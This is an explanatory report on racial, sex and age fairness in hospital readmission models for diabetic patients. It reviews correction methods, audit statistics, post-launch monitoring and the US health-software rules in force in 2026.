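The effect is reversed in Strack and colleagues' version of the Diabetes 130 data, where White patients have the higher recorded readmission rate. Reweighing would therefore give readmitted Black patients a weight of about 1.06, which would tend to raise Black patients' scores. Whether reweighing helps or harms a group depends on which group has the higher recorded rate, which a hospital can check before training a model.

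Reweighing can close a large gap. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a 2026 study of patients taking medication for opioid addiction, reweighing a logistic regression reduced the gap between Black and white patients on one measure from 0.30 to 0.01. The correction changed predictions for both groups, lowering the figure for Black patients from 0.65 to 0.42 and raising the figure for white patients from 0.35 to 0.41.

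### An early result for diabetic readmission

In 2022, Raza applied reweighing with logistic regression to the Diabetes 130 data and compared it with three other methods. The disparate impact ratio compares how often the model flagged disadvantaged and advantaged patients.

| Method | What it changes | Balanced accuracy | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 84.3% | 0.75 |
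| Reweighing | Weights of training patients | 80.2% | 1.01 |
| Disparate impact remover | Values of predictors | 67.7% | 0.91 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training, with a second model trying to guess the patient's group | 65.5% | 0.84 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Finished predictions | 62.9% | 0.13 |

On these figures, reweighing raised the ratio from below the four-fifths limit to almost exactly 1 and lowered accuracy by about four points. But several things about the figures are wrong or unclear.

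Raza's accuracy of 84.3 per cent is implausible if it is balanced accuracy, because Chowdhury and colleagues reached 62 per cent with one of the best models on this dataset. If it is ordinary accuracy, it is worse than the 88.8 per cent that comes from flagging no patients.

The uncorrected model's fairness figures don't fit the dataset either. Raza reports that the model's true positive rate was 11.8 points lower for the disadvantaged group, and that the gaps in true and false positive rates averaged 20.2 points. The false positive gap must then be about 28.5 points. If 11 per cent of each group returned within 30 days, the flagging rates would differ by about 27 points. For the ratio of those rates to be 0.75, the model would have had to flag 107 per cent of the advantaged group. Balancing the test data could explain some of this, but not the high accuracy as well.

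Raza's text and table also give different ratios for the last method. The ratio is above 1.25 in the text, which would favour the disadvantaged group, but 0.132 in the table, which would mean the method flags that group about an eighth as often as the other group. The method's other two fairness measures are negative, which fits the table better.

The definition of the age groups is a bigger problem. Raza combined patients aged 25 or under with those over 65 as one disadvantaged group, although the file's age bands can't separate patients at either point. Young patients are so rare in the data that they have almost no effect on the pooled figure. In Strack and colleagues' version, patients aged 30 or under make up less than 4 per cent of a group that combines them with everyone over 60. If a model flagged 20 per cent of the over-60s, 20 per cent of middle-aged patients and no young patients,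 the ratio of the combined group's rate to the middle-aged rate would still be 0.96.

Raza gives a single ratio for race, sex and age together without explaining how the three combine. A model that flagged too few Black patients and too many women could score close to 1. Raza also compares Black patients with everyone else in one part of the paper and white patients with everyone else in another, so Asian and Hispanic patients are grouped with white patients in the first comparison and with Black patients in the second.

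Raza counts every flag as a benefit, so the ratio would be just as good if reweighing had flagged extra patients at random. A hospital would also need to know how many readmissions the model caught in each group.

### Weighting small groups and marking missing data

In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) ran a much more careful test on the same dataset. They kept each patient's encounters together when they split the data, left race out of the predictors, and tested on 20,203 encounters, of which 2,254 were followed by readmission within 30 days.

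They compared two random forests. The first filled in missing values with the median or the most common category. The second also used indicators of which values were missing as inputs, and weighted training patients by race. Each weight was a racial group's share of a target population divided by its share of the data. Unlike reweighing, this makes a rare group count for more without changing its readmission rate.

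Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An also ran both versions on synthetic Medicare claims, which imitate real claims without describing real people.

| Measure | Diabetes 130, before | Diabetes 130, after | Synthetic claims, before | Synthetic claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Equalized odds ratio | 0.444 | 0.291 | 0.656 | 0.625 |
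| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |

After the correction, the demographic parity difference, which is the largest gap in flagging rates between any two racial groups, fell from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points on the diabetes data. But the equalized odds ratio got worse. Despite its name, this ratio leaves out false positives. It is the share of readmissions the model caught in the group with the lowest share, divided by the share in the group with the highest. If the model caught 60 per cent of readmissions in the highest group, it would have caught about 27 per cent in the lowest group before the correction and 17 per cent afterwards.

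Both changes are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the equalized odds ratio runs from 0.22 to 0.69 before the correction and from 0.10 to 0.55 after it. The highest and lowest rates can easily come from the smallest groups, and a test set of this size has only about a dozen readmissions among Asian patients.

Most of the apparent gain in fairness may have come from flagging, and therefore helping, fewer patients. If the scores of readmitted patients and other patients each follow a bell curve, the published AUROC and F1 figures imply that the first model flagged about 36 per cent of patients and the second about 24 per cent. Flagging a third fewer people in every group would by itself shrink the flagging gap from 20.6 points to about 14.

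The second model's better Brier score is not impressive either. Giving every patient the average risk of 11 per cent would score 0.10, less than half of either model's error. Both models were trained on balanced outcomes, which makes predicted risks far too high, and the second probably scored better only because its predictions were slightly less inflated.

The weighting may also have had little effect on the smallest groups. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An reduced the highest 5 per cent of weights to stop a few patients from dominating the model. Asian and Hispanic patients together account for less than 3 per cent of encounters, so if they had the highest weights, this step removed much of the extra influence the method was meant to give them.

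The method did not improve fairness on the synthetic claims, where the flagging gap rose from 69 to 73 points. This is weak evidence about Medicare patients, because synthetic records may not preserve the real relationship between race and illness, but it is a reason not to assume that the method works everywhere.

An earlier version of Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An's paper reported improvements in both accuracy and fairness. That result disappeared when they rebuilt the analysis from the raw data, so they withdrew the claim. They now describe a trade-off between fairness, calibration and the ability to rank patients.

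### Perfect fairness scores from a model that flags nobody

Flagging fewer patients narrows most gaps, and flagging nobody removes them. tidymodels' *Fair prediction of hospital readmission*, a worked example for users of the statistical language R, seems to have ended up with such a model. It uses one hospital stay for each of 71,515 patients in the Diabetes 130 data. It compares logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks on accuracy, AUROC and three measures of fairness gaps by race.

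The chosen model, a set of boosted trees, scored exactly zero on all three gaps. Its accuracy was 91.16 per cent, while predicting "not readmitted" for everyone would give 91.2 per cent. The software flags a patient only when the predicted risk is above 50 per cent, and hardly any patients score that high because fewer than 9 per cent are readmitted.

tidymodels acknowledges that the accuracy is no better than a blanket "no", but still describes the model as nearly fair and remarks that the best-performing models also tended to be the fairest. The model can rank patients to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.602. If a hospital lowered the threshold to 10 per cent so that it could use the ranking, the model would start flagging people and the gaps could reappear.

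The same effect can make a weak model look fairer than a better one. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hamdan, Wagle and colleagues (2024) tested three models on this dataset and concluded that accuracy and fairness conflict, because logistic regression was the least accurate and performed most evenly across racial groups. Logistic regression caught 1.7 to 5.0 per cent of readmissions, depending on the group, while XGBoost caught 4.2 to 9.4 per cent.

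The gap between groups is narrower for logistic regression because it caught almost none of the patients who were readmitted. In relative terms, its disparity was larger: patients in its best-served group were about three times as likely to be caught as those in its worst-served group, compared with just over twice for XGBoost. Hamdan and colleagues report false positive rates between 20 and 43 per cent, which look more like false discovery rates given how few readmissions the models caught.

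### A separate threshold for each group

Another approach keeps the same model and changes the threshold. Fairlearn, free software started at Microsoft Research in 2018 for measuring and correcting unfairness, demonstrates this on the Diabetes 130 data. It tries every possible threshold for each group and picks the combination that meets a chosen fairness condition with the least loss in performance.

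In the first demonstration, the model must catch the same share of readmissions among women as among men. The tool flags women with a predicted risk above 11.0 per cent and men with a risk above 10.4 per cent. To make the rates match exactly, it also randomly flags women between 9.6 and 11.0 per cent, each with a probability of 37 per cent. A man with a predicted risk of 10.5 per cent is therefore always flagged, while a woman with the same risk has a 37 per cent chance of being flagged. The thresholds are close because the model already worked almost equally well for women and men.

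The second demonstration requires equalized odds by race, meaning that the false positive and false negative rates must each match across racial groups. To meet this condition, the tool flags some patients at random, with a probability of 51.1 per cent, regardless of their risk score. The last two columns below come from multiplying the published probabilities.

| Race as recorded | Score ignored | Flagged despite a very low score | Not flagged despite a very high score |
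|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 44.5% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| Hispanic | 31.1% | 15.9% | 15.2% |
| African American | 10.7% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Caucasian | 7.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Other | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An Asian patient at very high risk would therefore miss follow-up more than a fifth of the time because of a random draw. The model appeared to rank Asian patients by risk more accurately than it ranked any other group, and changing thresholds alone cannot make both error rates equal between a group ranked more accurately and one ranked less accurately. The tool equalizes them by making some decisions at random, until the better-served groups do as badly as the worst-served. According to Fairlearn, philosophers call this "leveling down" because it takes from one group and gives nothing to another.

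Even the advantage that the tool removes may not be real. The training data contain about 450 encounters with Asian patients, of which only 40 to 50 ended in readmission. With so few cases, the model could easily have ranked these patients well through luck. If so, the tool would be randomising nearly half of the decisions about Asian patients to correct a difference that arose by chance in the sample.

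A hospital can avoid this by equalising only the false negative rate, which never requires ignoring a score. This approach also fits the purpose of most readmission programmes. In Fairlearn's 2021 tutorial on this dataset, which the blog post *Ethics in AI* reproduces, a flagged patient is recommended for a care programme, and the main harm is leaving out someone who will be readmitted.

Equalising false negative rates also has drawbacks. In Maryland, LACE caught 28 per cent of readmissions among white patients (31 of every 111) and 37 per cent among Black patients. Matching the Black patients' rate would mean catching another ten readmissions per 1,000 discharges of white patients. If one in six of the newly flagged patients returned, the hospital would need to flag 60 more patients to catch those ten. Many of the 60 would have a lower risk than Black patients just below the old threshold,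 who would still go unflagged. If the number of nurses stayed the same, other patients would lose visits.

Group thresholds also require staff to have each patient's race or sex on record at discharge, and treating people differently on that basis may be unlawful in some settings.

### Building the constraint into training

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that applies the fairness condition during training. The software trains an ordinary model and measures the gap between groups. If the model misses too many readmissions in one group, the software raises the penalty for missing a patient in that group and trains again. After many rounds, it combines the models into one with the lowest error the condition allows.

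This method needs patients' race during training but not at discharge, which makes it easier to use than group thresholds. Like them, it involves chance, because it picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction. The same patient could get two different predictions on the same day unless the hospital stores the first one.

Fairlearn's version of the method can also apply a fairness condition separately within each category of patients. For example, a hospital could require equal flagging rates for Black and white patients with heart failure, and separately for those without it. If Black patients have heart failure more often, the model may still flag more of them overall. This avoids a serious drawback of requiring equal flagging rates overall, which is that a sicker group is denied the extra help it needs. However, the approach depends on heart failure being recorded equally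 well in both groups.

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) tested a less strict version, which adds a penalty for unfairness during training and increases it step by step. In one model of 30-day readmission, penalising unequal predictions between racial groups improved the AUROC for Black patients. The effects conflicted in other experiments, including one on readmission by sex.

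In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) warn of a "portability trap", in which a correction that suits one setting fails in another. Hundreds of correction methods now exist, and they differ in how they define fairness and which groups they compare. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page similarly warns that its algorithms guarantee how close to zero they can bring a chosen measure of disparity, but that this does not make the results fair.

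### Correcting for combined groups

Most corrections deal with race and sex separately, which can leave disparities in groups such as Asian men. Lett and colleagues tested whether correcting for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex works better. Their models predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted, using 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital.

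The first of the two methods used, multicalibration, adjusts a finished model's scores. For each group within each range of scores, it compares the average prediction with the actual admission rate and corrects the scores until the two differ by no more than one percentage point. It skips groups that make up less than 0.1 per cent of the data, to avoid fitting noise.

The second method trains models to reduce the highest false negative rate of any group while keeping overall accuracy high. Unlike Fairlearn's race example, it doesn't require the rates to be equal, so making the model worse for a well-served group would gain nothing.

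| Average across combined groups | No correction | Race and sex separately | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, Beth Israel Deaconess | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At the children's hospital, the combined correction lowered the average false negative rate from 10.8 to 10.2 per cent. AUROC changed by no more than 0.01 at either hospital. The only noticeable loss was at the children's hospital, where flags became less reliable at very high thresholds.

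The method helped some groups more than others. Asian men's calibration error at Beth Israel Deaconess fell from 0.091 with separate corrections to 0.062 with the combined one. The false negative rate for American Indian and Alaska Native men fell only from 21.8 to 20.6 per cent, still far above the average group's.

These results count against the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy, but diabetic readmission would be a harder test. The Boston models had AUROCs of about 0.85, compared with 0.68 at best on the Diabetes 130 data, and admission is far more common than readmission. At Beth Israel Deaconess, a group with 0.1 per cent of the visits would have about 47 admissions. A group with the same share of the Diabetes 130 data would have about 11 readmissions, so the software would often be correcting for differences due to chance. Lett and colleagues also left age out of their groups,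 although age produces the widest gaps in the diabetes audits.

Another weakness of calibration is that it makes predictions match what doctors did. In these data, doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess admitted white patients on 39 per cent of visits and Black patients on 14 per cent. Chang and colleagues' matched comparison showed that age, complaint and urgency explain most of that difference but not all of it, and a perfectly calibrated model would reproduce the unexplained part.

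Checking groups defined by more than one attribute is still worthwhile where they include enough patients. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, which used records from the same hospital, checked only one attribute at a time.

### Should race be a predictor?

Leaving race out of a model doesn't remove its influence. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An excluded race, but their first model's flagging rates still differed by 20.6 percentage points between racial groups. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also excluded race, and it badly underestimated how ill Black patients were.

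Other predictors carry some of the same information as race. At the visit rates in Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients would make about 32 per cent of emergency visits in a hospital where they were a fifth of patients. A model that gives weight to these visits will raise Black patients' scores more often, even with no race field. Some of that difference may reflect real risk, so unequal flagging rates alone don't prove that the model is using race as a hidden predictor.

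The argument for including race is that patients with the same record can have different risks depending on their race. In Florida, LACE, which does not include race, underestimated Black patients' risk. Adding race as a predictor could correct that underestimate and direct more help to Black patients. Lett and colleagues included race and ethnicity as predictors, which they regard as imperfect stand-ins for racism and barriers to care.

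One objection to including race is that it can lower a Black patient's predicted risk as easily as raise it. The adjusted odds from the national claims study would raise a predicted risk of 10 per cent to 10.4 per cent, while those from the Alabama health system would lower it to 9 per cent. If Black patients in Alabama returned less often because they put off care, the model would lead hospitals to offer them less care because they had already received less.

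The two results also show that the weight for race depends heavily on where the data come from, so a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere could apply the wrong correction. The race field is often unreliable as well.

Medicine has been moving away from using race in clinical tools. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have stopped using race-based tools. Many of those tools estimate how well an organ works, where race is a poor substitute for biology. Readmission depends partly on money, housing and access to clinics, so race may predict it for social reasons. But measuring those circumstances directly would be more useful to the nurse who has to address them.

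For readmission, the evidence favours recording patients' race but not using it as a predictor. Using it would likely improve accuracy only slightly, since the adjusted differences are small, and their direction is uncertain. But without a race field, a hospital could not have discovered that LACE underestimated Black patients' risk in Florida, and could not check whether a new model had corrected the error.

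## What should a hospital decide and check before using such a model?

A hospital should first decide what will happen to the patients a model flags, and how many of them its staff can help. It should then test the model on its own recent discharges of diabetic patients, flagging only as many as staff can help, and compare error rates by race, sex and age. If a flag brings extra help, the most important error rate is the false negative rate, the share of readmitted patients the model failed to flag. From 28 December 2026, US rules will no longer require developers of certified health record software to disclose how their predictive tools perform, so hospitals will have to ask for this information in their contracts.

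### What happens to a flagged patient

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, set out a method for auditing clinical risk models and argue that missed patients should be the first concern when the outcome is readmission. A patient whom the model misses goes home without extra support, and an infection or a problem with medicines can continue unnoticed. A false alarm takes up nurses' time with an unneeded visit. Unstable housing, poor transport and lack of insurance already raise the risk of return in some groups. If the model misses more patients in one of those groups, people the programme is meant to reach go without its help.

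This argument depends on a flag being good for the patient. If a flag delays discharge by a day, a wrongly flagged patient loses a day at home and perhaps a day's pay, and has more exposure to hospital infections. In Maryland, LACE wrongly flagged about 139 of every 1,000 Black patients discharged and 98 of every 1,000 white patients. If each flag kept a patient in for one more day, Black patients would spend about 41 more unnecessary days in hospital per 1,000 discharges than white patients. A hospital that uses flags this way should give the false positive rate at least as much weight as the false negative rate.

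False alarms also matter when patients want the help but places are limited, because each false alarm takes a place that could have gone to a patient who will be readmitted.

### How nurse places set the threshold

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 diabetic patients in a month, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. Suppose also that its readmission model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| Score | Group A patients | Of whom return | Group B patients | Of whom return |
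|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | 70 | 14 |
| 10% | 220 | 22 | 150 | 15 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 140 | 7 |

If the nurses can follow up 60 patients, they can take only those with a score of at least 30 per cent. If they can follow up 190 patients, they can lower the cutoff to 20 per cent, and with 560 patients they can lower it to 10 per cent.

| Places | Threshold | False negative rate, group A | False negative rate, group B | Gap |
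|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 89% | 75% | 14 points |
| 190 | 20% | 67% | 46% | 21 points |
| 560 | 10% | 27% | 15% | 13 points |

The patients and their scores are the same in every row, but the gap widens and then narrows as the hospital adds places. A gap measured at one threshold is a poor guide to the gap at a hospital with a different number of nurses, so the audit has to use the threshold that the hospital will use.

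With 190 places, the hospital could make the two false negative rates equal, at about 61 per cent, by moving 36 places from group B patients with a 20 per cent risk to group A patients with a 10 per cent risk. But the nurses would then reach only about 40 of the patients who return, instead of 44. Whether equal rates are worth reaching fewer of these patients is a judgement about fairness, and the hospital's managers should make it openly rather than leave it to a software default.

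### Does the programme help the people it reaches?

A patient with a high score is likely to be readmitted, but a nurse may not be able to prevent it. For example, a model trained only to predict readmission would rank a man with advanced heart and kidney failure and a 30 per cent risk above a woman with a 12 per cent risk who went home without enough insulin. If a week of calls lowers his risk by one percentage point and a pharmacist's visit lowers hers by four, helping 100 patients like him would prevent one readmission, while helping 100 like her would prevent four.

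On average, follow-up programmes seem to help modestly. A 2014 meta-analysis by Leppin and colleagues pooled 42 randomised trials of various programmes to prevent readmission in many kinds of patients, and found an 18 per cent lower risk of readmission within 30 days. The DiaTOHC pilot showed no such benefit among diabetic patients, but it was small and could easily have missed one.

The patients at highest risk do not necessarily benefit most from extra support. The Camden Coalition in New Jersey ran an intensive programme for people with repeated hospital stays and several chronic illnesses. In a randomised trial of 800 patients, published in 2020, 62.3 per cent of those in the programme were readmitted within 180 days, compared with 61.7 per cent of the control group. Admissions fell sharply in both groups, because people who enrol after an unusually bad few months tend to have fewer admissions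 afterwards. A hospital that only compared its flagged patients' admissions before and after the programme would have credited the programme with the whole fall.

So equal error rates can still produce unequal benefits. In the example with 190 places, the nurses reach 18 patients in group A who would otherwise return and 26 in group B. Suppose the programme prevents 18 per cent of those returns in group A but only 10 per cent in group B, because the nurses phone in English and some patients in group B speak little English. It would prevent about three readmissions in each group, although an audit of the model alone would show group B doing better.

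When more patients qualify than the nurses can see, a hospital can fill some places by lottery among patients with similar scores, then compare readmissions a month later between those who got a place and those who did not. This is fair to the patients and shows whether the programme works. Detecting a fall in readmissions from 20 to 16 per cent would take about 1,440 patients in each set, and measuring the effect separately for each racial group would take the same numbers within each group. Most hospitals would have to pool their results with others.

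### Auditing the model on local patients

The KAISEN method has five phases: divide patients into groups, measure the gaps, look for a cause, try a correction, and monitor the model in use. Roy and colleagues tested each phase on synthetic patients with built-in gaps of known size, so their results show how the audit performs but don't measure the gaps in any real hospital. A hospital has two tasks to complete before the first phase.

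The hospital has to define the outcome the model predicts. An unplanned return to any hospital within 30 days is the best choice if the hospital can get other hospitals' records from insurers or a regional exchange. It should list observation stays and deaths at home separately so that it doesn't count either as a good recovery.

The hospital then has to gather all recent discharges that the software would have scored, which means those of adults with recorded diabetes, including repeat stays and patients who never came back, but excluding patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice. The model should use only information that staff have when it produces the score. Ideally, the hospital runs the software for some months without anyone acting on the scores. Otherwise, a flagged patient who stays well because a nurse called will count as a false alarm.

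Next come the false negative rate, the false positive rate and calibration for each race, sex and age group and for their combinations, all with confidence intervals. The main limit is the number of readmissions in the smallest group. Roy and colleagues use a standard formula for the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of readmitted patients in the smaller group and p is a typical error rate. The 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With a false negative rate of 40 per cent and a readmission rate of 11 per cent, a hospital would need these numbers:

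| Readmissions in the smaller group | Discharges needed | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 110 | 56 points |
| 50 | 450 | 27 points |
| 100 | 900 | 19 points |
| 400 | 3,600 | 10 points |
| 1,500 | 13,600 | 5 points |

The formula assumes two groups of equal size. If the other group is much larger, the smallest gap a hospital can detect shrinks by up to 30 per cent. Even so, many hospitals could detect only large racial gaps from a year of diabetic discharges.

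The audit's results should list, next to each gap, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the gap by age averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant in any of 16 prediction tasks. But the smallest age group had so few positive cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so reporting only "no significant difference" for age would have misled readers.

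Testing more groups also produces more false findings. Four racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 32 combinations, and one or two of them will probably look significant by chance. Roy and colleagues shuffle the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome to see how often a gap as large appears at random, then correct for the number of comparisons. They also report gaps for combined groups, such as uninsured Black patients, but did not test these for significance, and some of the groups had fewer than ten positive cases.

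### Is the model better than current practice?

Most hospitals already choose patients for follow-up using a nurse's judgement or a score such as LACE. A hospital should compare the new model with its current method by using each to select the same number of patients.

In the example with 190 places, the model finds 44 of the 103 patients who return, 18 in group A and 26 in group B. If the discharge nurses, choosing 190 patients by judgement, found 22 in group A and 16 in group B, the model would find six more patients overall but four fewer in group A. A hospital could still adopt the model, perhaps reserving some places for patients the nurses choose, but it should know that the change would leave group A worse off.

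If the audit finds a real gap, retraining the model on local data is a sensible first step. In Maryland and Florida, this narrowed the racial gap in the Medicare measure but did not close it.

Finding the cause of a gap is harder. Roy and colleagues' software is meant to identify whether a model relies too heavily on predictors that stand in for group membership or has learned from wrong outcome labels. It was right in all 144 tests in which there was at most one cause and the researchers specified which predictors to examine. When they specified the wrong predictors, it missed the true cause in all 48 tests, and in 36 of them it reported no material disparity. A report of no disparity looks the same whether or not the right predictors were examined, so the hospital needs someone who knows its records to choose the predictors and write down why.

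A hospital should directly check the error it cares about, because a correction can improve calibration without narrowing the gap in error rates between groups. In the tests of corrections, setting a separate threshold for each insurance group narrowed this gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. Recalibrating the scores within each group made them more accurate as probabilities but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs.

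### How gaps change after launch

A model that passes its first audit can develop new gaps between patient groups later. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such gaps in 1.74 million surgical cases at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 cases to predict unplanned readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, without using race as a predictor. They tested the models every three months from 2014 to 2023. About a third of the patients had diabetes, but 91 per cent were men and most operations were outpatient, so the results are only a rough guide to diabetic inpatients.

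At the start, the readmission model had an AUROC of 0.76 and identified 69 per cent of returns to hospital. Its miss rate was about two percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients, but that difference could be due to chance. Its miss rate was 14 points higher for women than for men (95 per cent interval 7 to 22). Women returned less often, so their scores probably reached the single threshold of 8.8 per cent less often. The near-equal error rates by sex in the Diabetes 130 data therefore don't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

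Over the decade, the readmission rate fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per cent and the unchanged model became less accurate. The racial gaps in accuracy and calibration stayed fairly stable, apart from a rise in the calibration gap in 2023. The gaps between men and women in accuracy and false positive rates widened because results worsened faster for men, who had a higher false positive rate from the start.

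Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of the model, which they updated whenever its calibration across all patients deteriorated. This happened six times. The updates had mixed effects:

- Overall accuracy and calibration returned to their original level or better.
- The sex gaps in accuracy and false positive rates shrank to near their original size.
- The racial gaps in accuracy and calibration hardly changed in size.
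- Calibration improved more for men than for women, which left a larger gap between them in later years than in the unchanged model, though this could be chance.
- The model caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013.

The last effect is a serious drawback for a hospital where avoiding missed patients matters most. It probably occurred because scores had become too high as readmissions grew rarer, which pushed more patients over the fixed threshold. Correcting the scores moved some of them back below it.

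The updates adjusted the model's scores without rebuilding it. The simplest adjustment shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, which leaves patients in the same order. A hospital that fills 190 places from the top of the list would help the same people before and after such an update. To change who gets help, the hospital would have to retrain the model, offer a different number of places, or use a correction that treats groups differently.

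### How quickly could a hospital notice?

Roy and colleagues monitor gaps with a running total called a CUSUM. After each batch of 1,200 patients, the software updates the total:

new total = max(0, old total + current gap − usual gap − 0.005)

In the monitor's running total, small random changes mostly cancel out, but a lasting increase builds up until the total passes an alarm level. At the middle of three alarm levels, the monitor detected 40 of 48 deliberate changes, after an average of 3,000 patients. All 27 of its false alarms were in one of the three sets of synthetic patients, and seven of the eight changes it missed were in another. An alarm level that works at one hospital may therefore not work at another.

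Diabetic readmission would be harder to monitor than the outcomes in these tests, which affected 17 to 38 per cent of patients. At a readmission rate of 11 per cent, a batch of 1,200 patients contains about 132 readmissions. If 30 per cent of patients belong to the smaller group, about 40 of those readmissions are in that group, and the gap in false negative rates will typically move by nine points from batch to batch by chance. Roy and colleagues' middle level sets the alarm at six times that variation, or about 0.56 here. A lasting five-point increase in the gap adds 0.045 per batch to the running total, so the alarm would sound after about 13 batches, or nearly 16,000 discharges.

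A more practical plan is to check each month what share of each group the model flags, and to calculate error rates once a year or less often, depending on the number of readmissions. The flagging rate uses every patient and can be calculated without waiting 30 days to see who is readmitted. In a batch of 1,200 patients, with about a fifth flagged, chance moves the gap in flagging rates by only about 2.5 percentage points. A sudden change gives staff a reason to investigate, although it can't show that the model is missing more patients.

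### US rules in December 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explicitly applied the ban to patient care decision support tools. Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's guide *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

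The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HHS explained in a January 2025 letter that the rule does not prescribe particular steps for identifying them. An audit by race, sex and age would be a natural way to show reasonable effort.

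Under the regulation's wording, as quoted by the law firm Baker Donelson, the first duty depends on a tool's inputs. It therefore covers a readmission model that uses age, even one that leaves out race. LACE does not use race, sex or age, so a hospital might not have to identify it under this wording, despite its nine-point racial gap in false negatives in Maryland. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

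It is unclear how strictly HHS will enforce the rule. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions harder to judge.

A second change could matter more. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is harm to one group from a practice that formally treats everyone alike. Most racial gaps in readmission models are of this kind, since nobody designs them. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may weaken that ban, but how far is unsettled. The nondiscrimination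 rule itself was still in place in November 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the new federal rules for health software, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

Those rules will reduce what hospitals can learn about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool, such as a readmission score. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. The HTI-5 rule will remove this requirement, along with the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the federal Government Accountability Office, reports that HHS published the rule on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 28 December.

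The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that wrote the rule, dropped some of its original plans. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary of the proposal, lists 34 of 60 certification criteria for removal, but the final rule removes 14. The final rule still eliminates the disclosures, which the proposal calls the "model card" requirement, as Pennic (2026) also reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

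According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that compliance costs discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were hospital purchasing and safety teams. This is a good objection for readmission models, because a purchasing team can compare two products' false negative rates, which a nurse at the bedside can't judge from one patient.

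Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. A hospital should add the false negative rate, false positive rate and calibration by race, sex and age, with the number of readmissions behind each figure. It should also record when staff overrule the model. In a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted treatment approvals, the software approved 62 per cent of requests in Texas, and human reviewers raised that to 84 per cent. Officials' records let outsiders see that reviewers reversed more than half of the software's non-approvals. A similar record of flagged and unflagged patients, broken down by group, would show whether nurses were correcting the model's mistakes or making new ones.

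A vendor may have little evidence to provide for diabetes. The DiaTOHC trial (which used DERRI), Rubin and colleagues' paper, and Hasan and colleagues' abstract do not show which racial, sex or age groups gained and which lost when a diabetes-specific model guided care.

### When the race field disappears

To audit a model by race, a hospital needs a record of each patient's race. In July 2025, Medicare officials stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several federal forms, including the one that staff complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Many of these patients have diabetes, the leading cause of kidney failure in the US.

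Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) describes how leaving out patients' race and ethnicity could affect quality ratings. Researchers used data on 6,895 dialysis centres from 2017 to 2020 to calculate each centre's death-rate rating with and without this information. Without it, 27 per cent of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15 per cent of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one. The actual number of deaths was the same in both calculations, so the ratings changed only because the formula produced a different expected number of deaths. The researchers could make this comparison only because the older records included race and ethnicity.

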